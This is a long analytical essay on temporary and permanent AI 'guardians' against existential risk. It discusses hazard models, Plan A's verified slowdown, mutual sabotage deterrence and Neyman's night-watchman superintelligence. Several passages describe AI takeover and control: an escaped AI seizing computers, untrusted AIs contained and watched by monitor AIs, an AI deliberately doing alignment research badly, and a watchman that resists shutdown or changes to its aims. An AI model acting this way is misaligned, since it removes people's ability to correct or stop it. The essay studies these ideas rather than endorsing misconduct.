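The condition applies to all threats together. If engineered diseases become steadily less dangerous but rival AI projects pose a constant risk of 0.01 per cent a year, the total hazard over time is infinite and civilisation eventually ends. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticises estimates that leave out such background risk. One study valued a $250 billion programme against biological catastrophes by counting all the years of life that people might have over the next million years. In its most favourable estimate,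 each year of life saved cost between about 13 cents and $5. When Thorstad added a 20 per cent risk of extinction per century from all causes, the cost rose to between $50 and $200, because humanity could survive a plague and still be wiped out by something else, leaving fewer future years of life to count.

The same paper shows that, to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, people would need a risk of extinction below about two in a million per century. But that calculation assumes the same risk in every century. A long future can still follow a century of terrible risk if the risk falls fast enough afterwards. In the example of the falling hazard, people have a 42 per cent chance of being wiped out in the first century and still have a 49 per cent chance of surviving for ever.

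### The guardian's own risk

Real guardians would not be perfect. Suppose that launching one carries a single chance, p, that it destroys civilisation itself, and that it otherwise works perfectly for 200 years while the danger keeps halving. The chance of surviving indefinitely is then 96 per cent multiplied by (1 − p). This beats the 49 per cent that people have without a guardian as long as p is below about 49 per cent. (It is a coincidence that the two figures are so close.)

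That limit is very high, but it depends on how fast the danger falls under protection. If the danger halves only every 100 years while the guardian serves, the limit drops to 42 per cent. If the danger doesn't fall at all, the guardian adds nothing to the chance of indefinite survival, and any risk it poses lowers that chance, though people might still want it for the extra 200 years.

Bostrom (2026) considers a similar choice in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, comparing the launch of a superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart condition. The patient might die during the operation, but without it faces a small daily risk of death that adds up over time. If people now alive have 40 years left on average and a superintelligence could raise this to 1,400, launching one increases their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. Bostrom deliberately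 counts only the lives of people who already exist, most of whom would otherwise die of age or disease. Someone who cares mainly about whether civilisation continues would not accept anything like that risk.

A guardian might also fail at any time during its term. Suppose it has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and that the danger outside keeps halving every 50 years. It should leave when the outside danger has also fallen to 0.1 per cent a year, which takes about 166 years. People then have a 79 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. If the guardian stays for 1,000 years, the chance is only 37 per cent, which is worse than having had no guardian, and if it never leaves, the chance is zero.

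So a permanent guardian with a constant failure rate also fails eventually, whatever the cause, and making it more reliable only delays this. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a comment on a Rethink Priorities model, calculates that with a constant risk of one in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving a further million years is about 1 in 10⁴³. It objects that assuming such a constant risk basically rules out a long-lived civilisation. The same objection applies to assuming that a guardian's failure rate can never fall. If the guardian could keep improving, its total risk might be finite too, but its supporters would then have to explain why its risk falls when everyone else's doesn't.

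Keeping the guardian can still be the better choice. If the danger outside its protection stays at 1 per cent a year, people can expect to survive for 1,000 years with this guardian and only 100 years without it.

The calculation is different if the guardian hands over to a successor AI, as Goertzel proposed, because the handoff carries its own risk. Bostrom summarises a model by the researcher Damon Binder that balances a steady background risk against the one-off risk of launching a superintelligence. The best time to launch is when the yearly proportional improvement in safety equals the yearly background risk. If a guardian fails at 0.1 per cent a year and its successor has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises that chance by more than about 0.08 percentage points. Researchers who were still making progress would therefore have good reason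 to ask for more time.

### Will the danger fall?

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations go through a "time of perils" after they discover powerful technologies. Some destroy themselves, and the rest learn to limit what they do and reach safety. If he was right, a temporary guardian could be enormously valuable, because it might protect people during the dangerous period.

Thorstad adds a time of perils to his model by assuming a 20 per cent risk per century, followed by a much lower risk. If the perils last two centuries and the later risk is 0.1 per cent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the risk never fell, the cut would be worth a tenth of a century. But if the perils last 20 centuries before the risk falls to 0.1 per cent, the cut is worth only 0.4 of a century. If they last two centuries but the later risk is 1 per cent, it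 is worth 1.6 centuries.

He compares this to a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to try hard to survive. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

A guardian that serves for two centuries raises the chance of reaching safety from 64 per cent to 100 if the perils last exactly that long, and from 1.2 per cent to 1.8 if they last 20 centuries. If the perils end only when people have learned something that they don't learn under protection, the guardian doesn't change the chance.

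Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall as far or as fast as this hopeful view requires. Sagan and Ord expect people to become wiser, but Thorstad thinks their accounts give little detail. Nations might unite and start caring about everyone's safety, but several countries each already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's population, so uniting would give them at most 20 times as many people to care about. Thorstad thinks a civilisation at high risk needs a far larger improvement.

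He is no more hopeful about settling other planets. That would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from natural causes over the next century at only one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all risks. A few colonists on Mars would be very unlikely to stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

These are good reasons not to assume that the risk will fall, but they don't show that it will stay high. Thorstad also sets aside the possibility that AI ends the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks, which he considers too large a question for his paper. The case for a permanent guardian depends entirely on that possibility. A temporary guardian has to leave behind something that keeps the risk low, so his doubts about people's wisdom apply fully once it is gone.

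### Spending on safety

The best developed argument that the danger will fall is an economic one. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, better technology makes people richer but also raises the hazard. People can lower the hazard by giving up some of what they could consume, for example by banning risky products or paying for systems that detect pandemics. The hazard is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, and δ̄ is a constant. The exponents α and β measure how strongly the hazard responds to technology and to consumption.

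When people are poor, extra consumption matters so much to them that they spend nothing on safety, and the hazard rises as technology improves. Once they are rich, extra consumption adds little to their lives and they have more to lose, so they spend more and more on safety and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that economists have proposed for pollution.

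Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially and its total is finite. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, too slowly for its total to be finite. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level and catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner favour values above 1, which they say match the economic evidence. In their simulation with γ at 1.5 and a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year today, the hazard starts to fall in about 25 years and people have a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely.

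They also consider a sudden jump forward in technology, which removes a section of the hazard curve. A perfect guardian would do the same if growth continued under its protection. A ten-year jump from today raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. With these settings, their formula implies that the hazard eventually halves only about every 170 years. By a rough calculation, a guardian that covered the next 200 years would therefore raise the chance of survival from 65 per cent to about 80 per cent.

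The model's planner can start spending on safety as soon as the guardian leaves. Real governments would probably be slower because they would be out of practice after 200 years, so the first years after the handoff could be much more dangerous than in the model.

Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model, by Aschenbrenner, for treating consumption as the source of risk, when people who fear AI and engineered diseases blame technology. In the newer model the hazard rises directly with technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it withstands his criticism. Some of his other objections still apply. He notes that safety research can create its own dangers, since a system that can push asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. Safety also benefits every country, which tempts each to let the others pay for it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that they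 assume the best possible policy and that a bad enough policy could reverse their results.

I think the assumption that β is larger than α matters even more. It implies that if people kept their consumption fixed and spent all further growth on safety, the hazard would fall. If the assumption is false, people in the model can avoid catastrophe only if consumption falls towards zero, which would itself amount to the end of civilisation. The assumption fails in Bostrom's worst cases, where destruction keeps its advantage over defence however much people spend. In those cases, a protected period would only postpone the catastrophe.

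### State risk and transition risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish state risk from transition risk. State risk depends on the level of technology people have reached, and they face it for as long as they stay at that level. People face transition risk when they develop new technology. For example, the chance that someone releases an engineered disease this year is mostly a state risk, while the chance that the first superintelligence turns out to be uncontrollable is mostly a transition risk.

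If the danger is state risk, stopping all technological progress is fatal in the long run, because the yearly hazard stays constant and the cumulative hazard grows without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might have been lower then, but people would face the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and after enough repetitions a standoff would presumably end in catastrophe. A guardian that froze technology for 200 years would keep people safe during its term and then return them to the same hazardous state.

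Their argument for speed applies to technology as a whole, and they accept that selective delay could work better. For example, holding back tools for engineering diseases while supporting vaccines may reduce the risk more than speeding up or slowing down everything. In another of their examples, safety measures improve on their own schedule, so faster progress in dangerous technology turns a finite total hazard into an infinite one. These examples support the kind of guardian Goertzel wanted, one that restrains dangerous research and lets protective research catch up.

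Transition risk, by contrast, depends on how many dangerous steps people take rather than how long they spend taking them. Suppose ten dangerous experiments lie ahead, each with a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation. People have a 60 per cent chance of getting through all ten, whether they take ten years or a thousand. The economist Charles Jones models risky technology this way, as a game of Russian roulette. Stopping for ever avoids the remaining experiments, but a guardian that bans them for 200 years and then leaves only postpones them. If it instead makes five of them safe while people carry them out, the chance of getting through all ten rises to 77 per cent, and nobody has to take those five risks again.

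Drawing a ball from Bostrom's urn is a transition risk, but if the ball is an easy way to destroy a city, it also creates a state risk that lasts as long as people remember the method. A guardian could supervise every draw and still leave behind a weapon that anyone can make.

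## Making the danger manageable before the guardian leaves

The bacterium that caused the Black Death still infects people every year. It no longer threatens civilisation, because better sanitation keeps most people away from infected rats and fleas, and antibiotics usually cure the disease if doctors give them early enough. Supporters of a temporary guardian can hope for a similar outcome with engineered diseases and rival AI projects. These would stay possible for ever, but by the time the guardian left, people would know how to deal with them, and the yearly risk would be low and falling.

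No single measure would make the danger manageable. An air filter can remove a virus, but it does nothing about a secret data centre, which would need a different measure, such as a treaty. The guardian could leave safely only if people had a way to manage every threat that could destroy them.

### Defences that make an attack survivable

Some defences against an engineered virus work even if nobody finds the attacker or identifies the virus. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If air filters halve the number of infections and good masks halve it again, each infected person infects 0.75 others on average and the outbreak dies out. If each person would normally infect twelve others, the outbreak is much harder to stop, because the measures together have to prevent about 92 per cent of infections.

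Measures too weak to stop an outbreak can still give people time to make a vaccine. If the vaccine takes 100 days and infections double every 5 days, one case becomes about a million by the time it is ready. If filters and masks stretch the doubling time to 20 days, one case becomes 32.

A guardian could restrict the tools for engineering diseases while people fitted the filters and built the vaccine factories. But an attacker can study those defences and look for a way round them. He might choose a disease that spreads through insects or food, choose one that people carry for months before they fall ill, or release several diseases at once.

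The prospects look better in computer security. A programmer who finds a flaw can fix it once and send the fix to every copy of the program, whereas nurses must vaccinate people one at a time. Programmers can also attack their own software before releasing it, and for some small, critical programs they can prove that certain kinds of flaw are absent.

AI helps attackers as well as defenders, though. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe current AI as superhuman at many aspects of cybersecurity and say its capabilities in that field double every five months. At that rate, if a hospital takes ten months to install a security fix, the attackers' tools will have doubled in capability twice before it finishes. The defenders may have equally good AI, but they have to protect every way into their systems because attackers need only one.

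Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think-tank, want the American government to speed up technologies that help society withstand and recover from disruptions caused by AI. They looked for policies that would cost little or bring clear benefits even if the worst risks never appear. Such policies would matter a great deal after a handoff. People might stop paying for a defence against engineered diseases if nobody had released one for fifty years, but they would still have a reason to maintain good ventilation if it also protected them from flu.

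Nobody has shown that defence will stay ahead of attack in either field for as long as a guardian might serve, let alone after it leaves. Other threats, perhaps including nuclear weapons, may have no defence of this kind. Even computer security good enough to stop thieves from stealing a powerful AI can't stop a rival from training its own.

### Institutions that take over the policing

Where defence fails, somebody still has to find attackers before they act. If human police take over this work, the AI's rule ends but the protection continues. That should satisfy people who object to living under a machine, but not those who object to cameras in every home. It could make matters worse for the second group, because police officers might use the cameras to help friends, hurt enemies or further their own ambitions.

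People could take over from the guardian in stages. The police would try to find attackers by themselves, and the guardian would watch and step in only when they missed one. This would test the police against real attackers instead of simulated ones.

It would take a long time to learn much from such a test. If the police stopped 300 attacks in a row, people could be about 95 per cent confident that the police miss fewer than 1 in 100. To be equally confident that they miss fewer than 1 in 1,000, people would need to see about 3,000 successes in a row. Serious attempts may be too rare for that, and new weapons could make the early results out of date. The guardian would also have to hold back until the last moment, and might then act too late. Officers who knew it would catch their mistakes might be less careful than they would be alone.

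One force's good record is also weak evidence about another force, so every country would have to pass the test and maintain its standards for as long as the threat lasted.

### Changing what people want

The guardian might instead use its term to make people less violent. Bostrom doubts this would be enough, because even far fewer people willing to destroy civilization could cause devastation.

The change would also have to outlast the people who first experienced it. About 130 million people are born each year, so at Bostrom's rate of one in a million, no punishment could deter about 130 of them. A guardian that raised one peaceful generation would have achieved little unless that generation raised the next one equally well.

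Peaceful motives could do more to restrain governments. A government that no longer fears its neighbours has less reason to strike first or to build a superintelligence in secret, but a new leader can revive those fears.

Drugs or genetic changes for everybody might work more reliably than persuasion, but they would give the guardian enormous power over what people think. It could make them content with whatever it did, and their opinion on whether it should leave would then be worth very little. Later generations might inherit that contentment without having chosen it.

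### Many AIs that check one another

Some alignment researchers think no single AI has to protect the world. They expect many well-behaved AIs to make it safer gradually, by speeding up alignment research and by demonstrating the danger clearly enough that developers take more care. These AIs would also use up what the researchers call "free energy", the opportunities a dangerous AI would need to grow explosively. For example, an escaped AI might try to take over poorly protected computers and make money by trading. If other AIs had already secured the computers and taken the easy profits, the escaped AI would find much less to exploit.

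On this view, people can keep postponing the danger instead of ending it with one decisive act, as long as each year's improvements delay it by more than a year.

The main objection is that small differences in growth soon become enormous. Suppose a hostile AI starts with a thousandth of the computing power of all the other AIs combined, and its computing power doubles every month while theirs doubles every year. It would catch up in about eleven months. The others would have to notice and stop it before then, which might require the powers that people hoped to do without.

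Defenders of the gradual approach reply that nobody can easily grow that fast alone. The "Asian Tiger" economies grew much faster than the rest of the world by trading with it, but slowed as they caught up. A country or company that refuses to trade has to make everything itself, and one that trades usually makes its partners richer too. This is good evidence about countries and companies but weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which might be able to design and build its own factories without help.

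The AIs would also have to be trustworthy. If most of them were copies of a few models, a single flaw could affect them all, and they might help a hostile AI instead of stopping it. If each one simply obeyed its owner, they could end up in the kind of standoff Herd fears, in which some owner eventually orders an attack. They also could not stop someone working without AI in a private laboratory unless somebody let them monitor that person.

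Still, if this route worked, it would come closer than most to ending guardianship. AIs would keep protecting people, but they would have many owners, and none could rule alone.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also keep one another from building a superintelligence. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) describe an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, perhaps by hacking its data centres or, in the extreme, bombing them. They think sabotage is relatively easy, so no state could expect to win by racing ahead.

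Mutual assured AI malfunction, the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project, is named after mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation. A nuclear power retaliates only after an attack, when everyone can see what has happened, but a saboteur has to act earlier, on a judgement that a rival's project has become too dangerous. Two governments could easily disagree about when a commercial AI project becomes a bid for dominance, and the state whose data centres were destroyed might treat the sabotage as an act of war.

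Sabotage also requires rivals to find the project. They can find a data centre the size of a small town, but may not find one that fits in a basement. Hendrycks and colleagues would keep dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands rather than rely on deterring them. Somebody would have to keep restricting access after the guardian left.

### A verified slowdown

A more ambitious idea is for states to agree on how fast AI may advance and check that everyone complies. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, recommends such an agreement, called Plan A, but does not predict that it will happen. In the paper's scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before AI would otherwise have taken over AI research completely, and postpone superintelligence until 2040.

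Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who helped write the plan, explains how two governments that don't trust each other could do this. They would first take joint control of new AI chips, which come from only a few factories. They would then trace existing chips through sales records or by looking for the power station's worth of electricity that a large data centre uses, and move them to sites the other side can inspect. The planners expect to find 98.5 per cent of the chips. They assume that China hides the rest and uses them to train a dangerous military AI, and calculate that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way.

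Developers publish their research. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that developers should be open about everything except the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Both governments gradually raise a shared limit on how capable AI may become. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it when AIs are about as capable as the most brilliant people, and put billions of copies to work on alignment and other problems.

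Plan A doesn't assume that these AIs are trustworthy. They work in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. This is stricter than the mutual checking described above, because the containment should hold even if some of the AIs are hostile. Plan A doesn't expect it to hold against a superintelligence.

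They also don't expect the deal to last. Treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before the final one expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The longer people wait, the further a hidden project can get and the cheaper it becomes to train a dangerous AI. Other risks, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, also add up in the meantime. Astral Codex Ten concludes that people should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

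In the scenario, humans are very sure by about 2040 that AIs are aligned, and give the AIs control of what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, which includes nuclear weapons. Presidents and other leaders still make policy, but if one of them tried to launch missiles during a coup, the AI would refuse. The slowdown is temporary, but it ends with AI taking over part of a guardian's work.

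### What if the deal breaks down?

Plan A holds back software but lets developers build many more chips, because its designers want to make AI more capable by using more computing power. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with wood. Computing power in the scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The planners estimate that every tenfold increase makes AI's rapid improvement of its own software about five times faster. If that process would have taken a year in 2030, it would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A country that broke the deal could also use every algorithm the deal had banned.

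The planners therefore want each side to be able to destroy the other's chips. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips also stop working unless the rival government keeps sending them an encrypted signal. If either country cheats, the other cuts off the signal and destroys the cheater's data centres.

Forethought, a research organisation, doubts that this would work. A few days' delay in detecting cheating could be fatal, because AI might already be superintelligent by then. Even if inspectors noticed in time, the cheater might have copied its models elsewhere, disabled the shutdown mechanism and sent troops to guard its data centres.

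Forethought worries most that if one country cheated, the other would choose not to strike. Under Plan A, a country has to attack even though it expects to lose its own data centres in return, whereas in a nuclear standoff the expectation of retaliation holds each country back. It would also have to destroy the cheat's chip factories and robots, which could otherwise rebuild the data centres quickly and would by then make up most of the economy. Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to lift restrictions on exporting its chips, and businesses would fight far harder to prevent destruction on this scale. A president who doubted the danger might decide to join the race instead of striking.

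Forethought suggests that people could program highly reliable AIs to bomb data centres whenever they detected a violation, instead of leaving the decision to humans. This would make the threat more credible, but the world would then depend on machines that could start a bombing campaign on their own judgement. Anyone who wanted a slowdown to avoid an AI guardian would have little reason to prefer this.

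A breakdown matters most if AI would have been fairly safe without a deal. A faster race could hardly worsen a 99 per cent chance of extinction. But if the chance was 10 per cent, and a shortage of chips would have kept AI from improving very fast, the deal could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

Forethought would start by banning new chips and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. Governments could allow more chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy factories they had already built. The drawback is that better software leaks to secret projects, and a small model that reasons in a form people can't read may be harder to supervise than a large one that reasons in words. Scher and colleagues' treaty would leave even less unused capacity for a sudden advance, because it halts the most dangerous research as well as limiting chips. They acknowledge that it would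 give up America's lead in AI, impose costs on industry and risk exposing secrets to inspectors.

Governments may not agree to any of this. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies said AI development needed to slow down. Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought countries could most easily agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He expected testing of models before release to be harder to agree on, and a limit on how fast AIs improve themselves to be harder still. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported that experts did not expect the two presidents to agree to a slowdown when they met later that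 month.

An AI guardian could start a slowdown by imposing terms that governments would never accept voluntarily, but that would not give them a reason to continue it after the guardian left.

### Settlements beyond Earth

If people lived on several planets, a catastrophe on one of them would not necessarily end civilisation. Suppose there are five self-sufficient settlements, each with a 20 per cent chance of destruction in a given century. If the disasters are unrelated, the chance of losing all five is about 1 in 3,000. But if there is also a 5 per cent chance of a disaster that destroys every settlement, the total risk stays above 5 per cent no matter how many settlements people add.

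Thorstad expects little from space settlement because engineered pandemics and AI could still reach people in space, although settlement does protect them from asteroids and volcanoes.

Distance would help protect a Mars settlement from a disease that spreads by accident, because the flight takes months and infected passengers would usually fall ill on the way. Distance would not help much against someone who made the disease on Mars or deliberately took it there. Bostrom guesses that a settlement of a million people would contain about one person willing to do this.

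Colonists probably couldn't escape a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth, since it could send spacecraft after them. Settling space might even make rival projects harder to prevent, because an AGI's factories would be easier to hide in a solar system full of factories than in an empty one.

### Would people use the time well?

Filters, police forces and treaties all take time to build, and so does a trustworthy successor. Even if a guardian removes every outside threat, the people it protects may not take the time it gives them. Thomas Cederborg's *Shutting down all competing AI projects* describes how this could happen. He makes very favourable assumptions, so that only one problem remains:

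1. A group of people find a way to make themselves more intelligent and keep improving the method. They try each new version on only a quarter of the group, in case it has side effects.
2. They build a limited AI that copies their minds into a computer, where they can think for as long as they like. It permanently removes the threat from every rival project and keeps everyone in the group calm and sane.
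3. The group can vote, by simple majority, to launch a "Sovereign AI" that will act on its own authority. The limited AI guarantees that this machine will pursue exactly the goal they choose. A majority can also take away a member's vote, in case an enhancement goes wrong.
4. A popular goal already exists, and nobody has found a serious problem with it. The group plans to go on enhancing itself and to study the goal for a very long time before deciding.
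5. The newest and most intelligent members realise that the latest enhancement has changed their values. The others could find out at any moment and take away their votes.
6. The newest members therefore press for an immediate launch. They know that the goal may have a hidden flaw, but if they wait they may lose all influence over details such as who can switch the AI off.

They might well succeed, because they are the most capable people in the group and probably the most persuasive. They can also truthfully warn that another round of enhancement might produce a powerful mind with alien values. They launch the AI almost at once, even though everyone has unlimited time.

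Cederborg calls this "internal time pressure". It is dangerous because a guarantee that the AI will pursue its goal does not help if the goal is bad. His example is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. One well-known version gives extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and this went unnoticed for many years. Cederborg thinks successfully launching that version would be far worse than extinction.

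The intelligence that let the group build its limited AI might not help it spot such a flaw. Cederborg says that putting a man on the moon takes a different skill from predicting how the project will affect society. Selecting people for the first skill could even produce a group that is worse at the second.

The scenario is unlikely, and Cederborg accepts that each detail makes it less likely. He uses the details to show that a guardian can remove all outside pressure without guaranteeing a careful decision. One possible case is enough to show this, but not to estimate how often people would rush.

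In his simpler example, which doesn't require enhanced minds, a large population controls the limited AI and can launch a Sovereign AI with a two-thirds vote. The majority has enough votes to launch one with the goal it favours, but a minority with different values is growing. Suppose the majority has 70 per cent of the vote and loses half a percentage point a year. It will fall below two-thirds in less than seven years, even if the guardian could protect everyone for 200 years. Its members may prefer to gamble on a goal they have barely examined rather than let people with different values choose later. This is a more serious worry than the first example because ordinary politics could produce it.

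The comments under Cederborg's essay mostly concern its original title, which said that a "pivotal act" AI might not buy a lot of time. The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that, by Yudkowsky's definition, an act that doesn't buy ample time is not pivotal. Martin Randall pointed out that the definition requires only a very positive event that greatly improves the chance of a good outcome, and Wentworth agreed. A third commenter doubted that anyone could know in advance whether an act would be pivotal.

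Cederborg changed the title anyway, because he decided the old one implied that launching the limited AI was good, which he had meant to leave open. Removing all rivals makes it less likely that one of them kills everyone, but more likely that somebody successfully launches an AI with a terrible goal. He also added a scenario in which the launch is clearly good, because it saves people from another AI that would almost certainly have killed them. They then choose a new AI's goal in a hurry and miss a flaw in it, and humanity dies out contentedly over a few dozen generations.

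None of the commenters challenged the original scenario. Ending the race with outsiders does not stop the insiders from racing one another, whatever people call the act.

A guardian could reduce this pressure by refusing to allow any launch for a fixed period, regardless of how people voted. The newest members in Cederborg's scenario would then gain nothing by hurrying, which is an unexpected advantage of a fixed term like Goertzel's. But the rush could begin again as the period neared its end, and a majority that expected to lose its position might use the delay to change who could vote.

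### Which problems can wait for better AI?

People would need less protected time if they could leave some of the work to later, more capable AI. Plan A depends on this, since its designers expect AIs to do most of the alignment research. An untrustworthy AI might deliberately do that research badly. To reduce this risk, the plan is to start with AIs that people can still contain, use them to make the next ones more reliable, and trust AIs with more only as the evidence improves.

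In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, and that people would face a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse, including how to deal with new weapons of mass destruction and who may claim resources in space. They argue that people can't always leave these problems to future AI, because some of the decisions may come before AI is good enough to help.

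A guardian would change which problems people can postpone. If it reliably prevented attacks, they could leave the design of better vaccines to AIs that don't exist yet, because a delay would do little harm and they could test the results. But they would need to settle the rules for controlling the guardian before it starts operating, because whoever controls it on the first day can decide who gets a vote, how large a majority a launch requires and whether anyone may change those rules. A more capable AI might later give excellent advice on these rules, but by then the people in charge could be free to ignore it.

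Cederborg thinks the search for flaws in proposed goals can't wait either, because the people who need the answers may be too rushed to look for them. He considers the work practical even though nobody knows what a good goal would be, because explaining what is wrong with a bad goal makes it less likely that anyone will choose it.

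## Keeping a narrow protector permanently

Vaccines, police forces and treaties might manage most catastrophic threats but leave a few that only an AI guardian can stop. The guardian could then give up its other work and protect people only from those few. People would run their own economies, laws and laboratories, and the guardian would intervene only to stop something like an engineered plague or a rival superintelligence. Supporters of this arrangement accept that some protection has to last as long as the threats do, and they try to keep its scope narrow enough for people to tolerate.

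### The night watchman

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (Neyman, 2025), Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment, proposes that once people know how to align AI, they should create an artificial superintelligence (ASI) whose job is to keep the world at peace. Someone later told him that the researchers Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had considered a very similar idea in 2022, under essentially the same name.

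The name comes from the night-watchman state, a term in political theory that the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised for the smallest government that can keep the peace. It protects people from violence and theft, and it breaks up any militia that might stop it from doing so. Neyman gives a machine the same two duties in relations between countries.

He imagines that the United States and China are racing towards superintelligence, that people expect it within a year or two, and that researchers have more or less solved alignment. The world would still be dangerous. If many people had powerful AI, a few might use it to make biological weapons. If only one country had it, others might start a nuclear war to avoid being at its mercy. A treaty to build a shared watchman would give both sides a way out of the race.

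The watchman would prevent invasions, genocides and large biological attacks, and leave ordinary murders to national police forces. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would warn Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy its weapons without hurting anyone. The watchman would have to monitor the world closely enough to detect these threats in advance. Detecting a home laboratory is harder than detecting an army, which is easy, but Neyman guesses that it isn't very hard.

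Goertzel's Nanny was supposed to help end disease and scarcity as well. The watchman has no mandate to improve anybody's life, so governments that disagree about what a good life is could still agree to build it. A reader objected that people who could align a superintelligence this well might do better to tell it to make humanity flourish. But they would then have to agree, during an arms race, on what flourishing means.

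### What it does about rivals

Unlike a state, which can tolerate rich and clever citizens, the watchman can't tolerate another superintelligence as strong as itself, because it might lose a fight. Neyman would have the watchman either block training runs that could produce one or inspect the new AI to make sure it would never do anything the watchman exists to prevent. Inspection might involve supervising the whole training process.

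He doesn't want this to hold AI back forever. The watchman should keep improving itself, or build stronger successors with the same goals, and raise the limit on what it considers safe for others to build. He is open-minded about where it would get the resources, and suggests it might earn them by taking part in the world economy.

This could make the watchman extremely powerful. Suppose it can safely supervise AIs up to a tenth as capable as itself, and other developers want to double the capability of theirs every year. To avoid holding them back, the watchman has to double its own capability every year. After ten years it would be about 1,000 times as capable as the machine that governments approved. Each upgrade could also change its goals. If it paid for the upgrades by trading, it might end up owning much of the economy, because it would be better at trading than anyone else.

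The alternative is a protector that stays as it is and never raises its limit on everyone else's AI. It would be easier to trust, but it would hold other AI below that limit for as long as it lasted.

### Who can change it, and whether it ends

Neyman wants the major powers to first write down the watchman's duties, as AI developers do when they publish descriptions of how their models should behave. They would then train the watchman openly enough for each power to check that it follows the agreed text and that nobody has hidden a back door in it. He admits this may be too much to expect, but thinks a process that the powers mostly trust is realistic.

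Neyman is optimistic that countries could agree on the treaty's text because the American states managed something similar when they wrote their constitution. They disagreed about the slave trade and how many votes each state should have, but they compromised because almost any union was better for them than none. Such compromises can also do harm. The one on the slave trade stopped Congress from banning it for twenty years, and Americans abolished slavery only after a civil war that a night watchman might have had to prevent. Neyman accepts that his treaty might need a similarly ugly exception, such as permission for China to invade Taiwan.

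No text can cover every case, so somebody has to interpret it. Neyman suggests something like a court, made up of people, AIs or people with AI assistants. The powers could also instruct the watchman to work out what a particular panel would have decided, or what a fair bargain between the powers would be.

Once running, the watchman would resist any attempt to switch it off or change its aims outside a procedure agreed beforehand. Neyman thinks changing its duties or retiring it should require a consensus of the world's major powers. This makes both hasty and necessary changes unlikely. If ten powers each had a 90 per cent chance of approving an urgent correction, and decided independently, all ten would approve it 35 per cent of the time.

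The rule shouldn't name the United States and China, because they may not matter much in a hundred years. Neyman compares naming them to living under an old treaty that still gave the Vatican great power. But the watchman needs a way to tell which countries count. Military strength would be a strange test in a world where no country can successfully attack another, and population and wealth would favour different countries.

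The watchman has no end date, though Neyman calls it a transition. He imagines countries using the peace to negotiate a world government, much as the American states did, and leaves its design to later generations with much better AI advisers. The watchman would allow such a government as long as nobody was forced to join. But nothing obliges countries to form one, and if the threats remain, they can't safely retire the watchman until something else takes over its work. One reader recommended a science-fiction novel in which something like the watchman stays in charge of the universe permanently, and tentatively favoured that arrangement.

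### Peace on whose terms?

Several readers doubted that keeping the peace was as simple as it sounds. One asked what the watchman would do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people, or if a government began to massacre a minority in one region and the minority tried to secede. The watchman might intervene, let other countries intervene, or protect the government's borders, but in each case it would be taking a side in a political dispute.

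Another reader raised a problem with negotiations. Countries now bargain knowing that war is the last resort, which affects what they will accept. If the watchman bans war, every negotiation depends on what happens instead when talks fail. Suppose two countries both claim a river valley. If the default is that everyone keeps what they already have, the country that holds the valley has no reason to give up any of it, so the watchman would have decided the dispute by preventing a fight.

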